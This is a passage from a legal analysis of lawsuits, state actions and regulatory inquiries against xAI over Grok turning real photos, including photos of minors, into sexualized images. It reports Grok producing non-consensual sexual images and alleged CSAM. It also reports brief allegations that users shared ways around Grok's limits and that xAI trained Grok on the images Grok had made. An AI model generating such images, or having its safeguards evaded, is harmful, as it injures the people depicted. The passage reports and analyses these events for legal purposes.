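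The likeness statute gives her a better way to claim xAI's profits, but she would have to show that they came from using people's pictures. X Premium cost $8 a month, so the use of a picture would have to bring in about 94 monthly payments to add another $750, even before xAI deducted its costs.

### Court orders to change Grok

An order to change Grok may matter more than money to people who fear that someone will alter another of their photos. The plaintiffs could seek that order for the whole group without showing that common questions predominate over individual ones. They would mainly have to show that xAI had treated the group in the same general way, so Judge Pitts could refuse to certify a class for damages and still certify one for an injunction.

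To get a court order against xAI, at least one plaintiff would have to face a real threat of being harmed again. Doe fears new pictures, but she would need evidence that Grok could still make them. The order would also have to be specific enough for xAI's engineers to know what to block, such as a ban on edits that put real people in more revealing clothes rather than an instruction to "stop harming women." Doe's lawyers want the court to monitor compliance. An engineering professor told KQED that if the plaintiffs forced xAI to change, its competitors would take notice.

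They also ask for abatement, which means removing a public nuisance. In 2017 a California appeals court largely upheld an order making paint companies pay into a fund to remove old lead paint from homes. The fund did not compensate people the paint had injured. A similar order might make xAI pay to find and delete surviving copies of Grok's pictures, including those still at direct web addresses. It could not cover copies that strangers had saved on their own devices. Doe's lawyers do not describe such a programme, and they would first have to win their public nuisance claim, which is one of their weakest. An injunction could require much of the same work on firmer legal grounds.

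## Other lawsuits over Grok's images and whom they blame

Since Doe sued in January, other victims, a city and three states have sued xAI over Grok's images, and xAI has sued one of its users. The victims blame the company for making the images. The city and states mostly blame it for telling consumers that Grok was safe. xAI blames the user who requested the images.

| Who sued, in 2026 | Defendants | Legal basis or main accusation | Latest step reported |
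|---|---|---|---|
| Three Tennessee teenagers, 16 March | xAI, later also Stability AI | Federal law on child sexual abuse material, plus California law | Amended complaint, July |
| Baltimore, 24 March | xAI, X and SpaceX | City consumer protection ordinance | Complaint |
| xAI, July | A Grok user | Breach of xAI's terms of service | Complaint |
| An abuse survivor, August | xAI | Allowing abusive images and training Grok on them | Complaint |
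| Virginia, 23 November | xAI, X and SpaceX | Consumer Protection Act | Complaint |
| Oregon, 23 November | xAI, X and SpaceX | Unlawful Trade Practices Act | Complaint |
| New Mexico, 1 December | Musk, xAI, X and, in most reports, SpaceX | Unfair Practices Act | Complaint |

The press has reported no ruling on the merits in any of these cases. Several other people, including Ashley St. Clair, have sued only on their own behalf.

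### Images made through another company's app

The Tennessee teenagers filed their proposed class action in San Jose, where Doe is suing. Their *Class Action Complaint* (2026) alleges that xAI knowingly produced, possessed and distributed CSAM made from real images of them. Lieff Cabraser, one of their law firms, says that the man who made the images used xAI's technology through an app on his phone, and that the authorities later arrested him.

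Another company made the app. According to the complaint, xAI licenses its model to outside firms, often based abroad, which sell subscriptions, and xAI's servers generate the images that subscribers request. The teenagers accuse xAI of trying to "outsource the liability" for a dangerous tool. They did not sue the app's maker, perhaps because an American judgment against a small foreign company can be hard to collect.

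The app gives xAI a better chance of shifting the blame than it has in Doe's case, because the app's maker presumably chose how to market it and could have added its own filters. In Doe's case, xAI's own @grok account took the request and posted the picture, with no other company in between.

The teenagers' lawyers answer by describing how image models work. The model starts from visual static and refines it step by step into a picture, and the user controls none of those steps after making the request. The lawyers conclude that the result is, "in a technical sense, the model's own creation". Doe's lawyers could use this passage almost unchanged, but it wouldn't settle the Section 230 question because they would still have to meet the material-contribution test.

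Six of the teenagers' thirteen claims resemble Doe's: design defect, negligence, public nuisance, intentional infliction of emotional distress, unfair competition and violation of the California likeness statute. Three others are brought under Masha's Law, the federal statute that might also let South Carolina Roe sue for at least $150,000.

Under that law, the teenagers have to prove that xAI acted knowingly. They allege that the company knew what kind of images Grok could and would produce. A court may decide that this isn't enough, because expecting people to misuse a tool is different from knowing about a particular picture. They also bring a federal claim that xAI profited from a sex-trafficking venture. That claim looks strained, because the trafficking statute requires a commercial sex act and an AI-generated picture doesn't record one.

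### Two more plaintiffs and a second AI company

By the end of July the teenagers' lawyers had amended the complaint to add two plaintiffs and a second defendant, Stability AI, according to Lieff Cabraser (2026). Stability AI is the British company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion.

Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* reports that, according to one of the new plaintiffs, xAI sent a tip about her case to the national clearinghouse in February but included only the original photo. When the police asked for the generated images and for information that would have helped identify the user, xAI allegedly did not respond. If this account is right, xAI kept enough information to connect a user, a photo and the generated images. Doe's lawyers would need that information to find the members of her class.

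Adding Stability AI creates a problem for the plaintiffs. In March, Lieff Cabraser said that xAI had refused safety measures "used by every other major AI company", but the firm now alleges that another well-known company's model also produced such material. xAI can cite this allegation to dispute that the industry had a common standard. Doe's lawyers make a similar claim about industry standards. Each company can also argue that the other's model made a particular image.

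Even so, the teenagers' complaint supports the claim about standards better than Doe's. It cites guidance from Thorn, a child-safety nonprofit, for adversarial testing, for which Doe's lawyers cited no document. It also lists measures that Doe's complaint omits, such as watermarks and hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known abusive images. Hash matching would not have helped Doe, because Grok had only just made the picture and nobody could have had its fingerprint.

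The complaint also argues that a model able to make sexual images of adults can't be kept from making them of children. If the lawyers can prove this, it will help explain why companies that want to protect children also block pictures like Doe's. But the claim is sweeping, since software can estimate a person's age and refuse some requests, even if it makes mistakes.

### Whether the cases might be joined

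The teenagers want to represent everyone in the United States whose real images as minors Grok turned into sexualized ones with identifiable features. The definition doesn't require Grok to have published anything, so it seems to fit South Carolina Roe better than the class Doe proposed in January does, although Roe is a plaintiff in Doe's case. If judges certified suitable classes in both cases, Roe's lawyers would have to make sure that a judgment or settlement in one didn't end her claims in the other.

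Federal judges can join cases that share a question of law or fact. These cases share several, including how xAI trained Grok and what its filters blocked, but the press has reported no order joining them. A full merger would be awkward because the teenagers' case involves federal child-exploitation law and a second AI company, and Jane Doe's case involves neither. The judges could more easily coordinate the exchange of evidence, so that xAI's engineers testify only once about the same software.

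### The allegation that Grok learned from its own abusive images

In August an abuse survivor filed another proposed class action in a California federal court. She alleges that xAI knowingly lets Grok make sexual images of people without their consent, including CSAM, and then trains Grok on those images, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. The press has not reported a judge joining this case with Doe's either.

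If xAI saved Grok's sexual images and trained a later version on them, that version would probably become better at making more. Doe's lawyers allege only that xAI failed to filter its training data. The August suit alleges something worse, that xAI added abusive material made by Grok to that data.

This would also weaken the argument that the users are to blame, because only xAI can decide to train a model on the pictures they request. The allegation is unproved, and the plaintiff would need records of what went into the training set to prove it. Evidence that xAI stored the images would not be enough, since a company may keep files for the police or to improve a filter.

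If she is right, deleting a picture from X would not undo its effect on the model. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission addressed a comparable problem by making the photo app Everalbum delete facial-recognition models built from users' photos. A similar order against xAI would be expensive, and Doe's lawyers would have reason to ask for one only if they could show that xAI had trained Grok on pictures of their clients.

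### xAI's case against a user

Moon (2026) reported on 16 July, in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*, that xAI had sued a man over sexual images of adults and children. He also faces criminal charges. xAI filed the suit in northern Texas, and the court assigned it to Judge Reed O'Connor, who also presides over xAI's suit against St. Clair.

xAI's reasoning, as Techdirt quotes it, is a simple contract argument. The man agreed to terms that forbid "undressing or nudifying real persons" and sexualizing children. He broke them. The terms also contain an indemnity clause, a promise to cover the company's losses from claims connected with his use of Grok, so he should pay if his victims sue. xAI presents itself as a company that draws a "bright line" against abuse and enforces it, and cites much the same figures on reports and arrests as in its Minnesota case.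 The new plaintiff's account of her own case suggests that the number of reports says little about how useful each one was.

Techdirt's criticism carries some weight because its writer has long argued that users, not platforms, should be responsible for what users do. He objects that Musk promoted the trend by having Grok put him in a bikini and calling the result "perfect", and that xAI's complaint omits the company's role in building and promoting the tool. One reader replied that the writer's own view supports indemnity, since indemnity shifts the cost to the wrongdoer.

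The reader is right about the principle, but this clause may be too general to work. In *Ethyl Corp. v. Daniel Construction* (1987), the Texas Supreme Court held that a contract makes one side pay for the other's negligence only if the parties specifically write that into it. The passage Techdirt quotes covers "any and all claims" but doesn't mention xAI's negligence. If Texas law governs the contract, the clause may not cover the accusation that matters most to xAI, that it designed Grok carelessly.

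Another reader suspected that xAI hoped the man would not defend himself. The company could then win by default, without anyone arguing that an ordinary user shouldn't have to pay for its lawsuits. No evidence shows that this was xAI's plan, but a man facing criminal charges has good reason to say as little as possible in a civil case.

Victims could still pursue claims against xAI even if it won an indemnity claim against a user. An indemnity clause determines who ultimately pays, but only among the people who agreed to it. If the stranger who asked for Doe's picture had agreed to such a clause, xAI could try to recover from that person whatever it had to pay Doe, but she could still collect from xAI first. xAI might recover very little, because few individuals could pay the costs of a class action.

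In its complaint, xAI accuses the man of having "manipulated Grok to create" the images, which implies that he gave the instruction and Grok created the picture. Doe's lawyers could quote this when xAI argues that only users create content. It isn't a binding admission in her case, and xAI can say that people also speak loosely of a camera "creating" a photo. The indemnity clause supports xAI's argument, since it refers to "content you generate". Neither phrase can settle who made the picture under Section 230, but xAI's lawyers will have to explain why the company described the same process in two ways.

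### From a joint letter to lawsuits by public authorities

On 23 January, the day Doe sued, 35 attorneys general of states and territories wrote to xAI. According to the Wisconsin Department of Justice's *AG Kaul, Bipartisan Coalition of AGs Demand Action from xAI* (2026), they asked how xAI would make Grok unable to produce such images, remove those it had already made, act against the users responsible, and let X users control edits of their content. They accepted that xAI's recent limits seemed to have reduced the number of images, but wanted assurance that the limits would last.

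The letter had no legal force. It came three weeks after Grok altered Doe's photo, so it can't show what xAI knew at the time. It mainly helps Doe's request to change Grok, because xAI can't easily claim after January that it didn't know which changes people wanted.

California acted separately and did not sign the letter. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in January and sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter, giving it five days to confirm what it was doing. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* cites the state's deepfake statute, its criminal laws and its unfair competition law. Doe also relies on the unfair competition law, but the state would find it easier to use because a public prosecutor need not have lost money or property. Bonta has not sued, and on 23 November Barmann (2026) noted in *Two States File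 Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images* that his office had given no update since January.

Baltimore was apparently the first public authority to sue. City of Baltimore's *Complaint* (2026) seeks civil penalties and an injunction under the city's consumer protection ordinance. The city accuses xAI of promoting Grok as a safe, general-purpose assistant for everyday people, Insurance Journal (2026) reported.

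### Why Virginia and Oregon sued for consumers

In November, Virginia and Oregon became the first states to sue over Grok's images. They coordinated their cases and both hired the law firm of Matthew Platkin, New Jersey's former attorney general. SpaceX had told investors in October that Virginia was considering legal action, according to *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk’s SpaceX over Grok’s sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026).

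Both states rely on consumer protection law, which changes who counts as injured. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, said in his office's *Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX* that he was suing for the millions of Virginians with X accounts whom the company had falsely assured that their images would be safe. That group can include people whose photos Grok never altered. Unlike Doe, the state doesn't have to prove anyone's severe distress, find the people in the pictures or persuade a judge to certify a class.

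Virginia, however, has to prove that the companies misled people. Some of the statements it challenges are X's January announcements about new limits, which can't have caused what happened to Doe because she had already found her picture by then. Oregon's case depends less on those announcements because the state also accuses the companies of hiding risks they knew about and of practices it calls "unconscionable", as Silverman reported.

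Much of the evidence Virginia cites is already public. According to Rankin, it includes published instructions telling Grok to "assume good intent" and not to take words such as "teenage" as proof that someone was underage. The state also says that users openly shared ways to get around Grok's limits and that the companies were slow to respond. Much like Doe's lawyers, it argues that the January paywall made the images "profitable" instead of stopping them.

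The more damaging allegation is Virginia's claim that Musk led a decision to use sexual content to set Grok apart from competing chatbots and increase profits, according to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026). xAI publicly marketed Grok as permissive, but showing who decided this and why would take internal messages or testimony. The attorneys general also said that Grok's images had victimized millions of people. The published estimates don't establish that because they count images rather than people.

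Virginia wants $2,500 for each willful violation, so the total depends heavily on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted ten misleading statements, the penalty would be $25,000. If it counted each of a million account holders who read them, the penalty would be $2.5 billion. The money would go to the state, not to the people in the pictures. Both states also want the companies to give up money they made from the alleged violations, a remedy Doe probably can't get under California's unfair competition law.

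### New Mexico sues Musk himself

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, went further on 1 December by suing Musk personally (Willis, 2026, *New Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok images of children*). The state says Grok made dozens of sexual images of New Mexican adults and children without their consent. It is seeking $5,000 for each willful violation, twice what Virginia wants. It also alleges that xAI trained its software on photographs from X without telling the people who posted them or getting their consent.

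In the allegation most relevant to Doe, New Mexico alleges that employees, testers and users repeatedly told the companies that Grok tended to make such images. MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk and xAI over Grok child abuse images* (2026) describes "years of warnings", but the state's announcement doesn't date them, according to Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok* (2026). The dates matter because a tester's warning from November 2025 would be strong evidence that xAI was reckless when it opened the feature to everyone, while a complaint from mid-January would show only that xAI knew what the press had already reported.

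### Investigations in Europe and Britain

In January, Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X, and the European Commission opened one under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. By April, SpaceX was warning investors that it could lose access to some markets because of inquiries into such images, including one in Ireland, according to The Star's *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026). Jess Asato's lawsuit in London is a private claim, separate from these inquiries. The regulators apply their own laws, so a fine in Brussels or London would not show that xAI had wronged Doe under American law. Their reports could still reveal what X and xAI knew about the risks before releasing the feature.

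### What Doe could use from the other cases

Of everything these cases could produce, Doe most needs xAI's internal documents. If xAI gives the Tennessee teenagers its test results or messages about safeguards, her lawyers can ask for the same files. In *Foltz v. State Farm* (2003), the Ninth Circuit strongly favoured giving people in related lawsuits access to evidence already handed over under a secrecy order. Records about the model's training and filters would concern the technology behind her own picture, while records about third-party apps would be of little use to her. Her case could also help the others, because it is ten months older than the first state suits.

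The next most useful result would be a ruling in the teenagers' case that xAI creates the images its model generates. Judge Pitts would not have to follow it, but it would come from a judge in the same district applying the same Ninth Circuit decisions, so he would need a reason to reach a different result. If xAI counts as a creator even when the request arrives through another company's app, it should certainly count as one when its own account posts the picture. The teenagers might also lose because of the app, and Doe's lawyers could then argue that her case should survive because no other company's app was involved.

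If a state proves facts against xAI in court, she might be able to rely on them in her own case. In *Parklane Hosiery v. Shore* (1979), a federal agency had shown in court that a company's statement to shareholders was misleading, and the Supreme Court let private shareholders use that finding in their own lawsuit. The issue has to be the same in both cases. A finding that xAI had rejected a workable filter in December might help her a great deal, but a finding that X's announcements in January misled consumers wouldn't prove that Grok was defective.

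Doe could probably make more use of a victory for Oregon or New Mexico than of one for Virginia. A federal court gives a state court's judgment the same effect that the state's own courts would, and Virginia's courts generally let only the parties to a case rely on its findings.

xAI could not use a victory over a state to bind Doe in the same way, because she would have had no chance to argue that case. A settlement would probably give her little evidence, since companies usually settle without admitting fault. But if it required xAI to block these edits permanently, xAI could argue that she no longer needed a court order of her own.

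The teenagers' federal claims would not help Jane Doe, who was an adult in her picture. She also couldn't collect a share of civil penalties. A win for xAI against its user would give Judge Pitts little guidance on Doe's case, particularly if the man never answered the complaint, because no court would have decided how much xAI was to blame.
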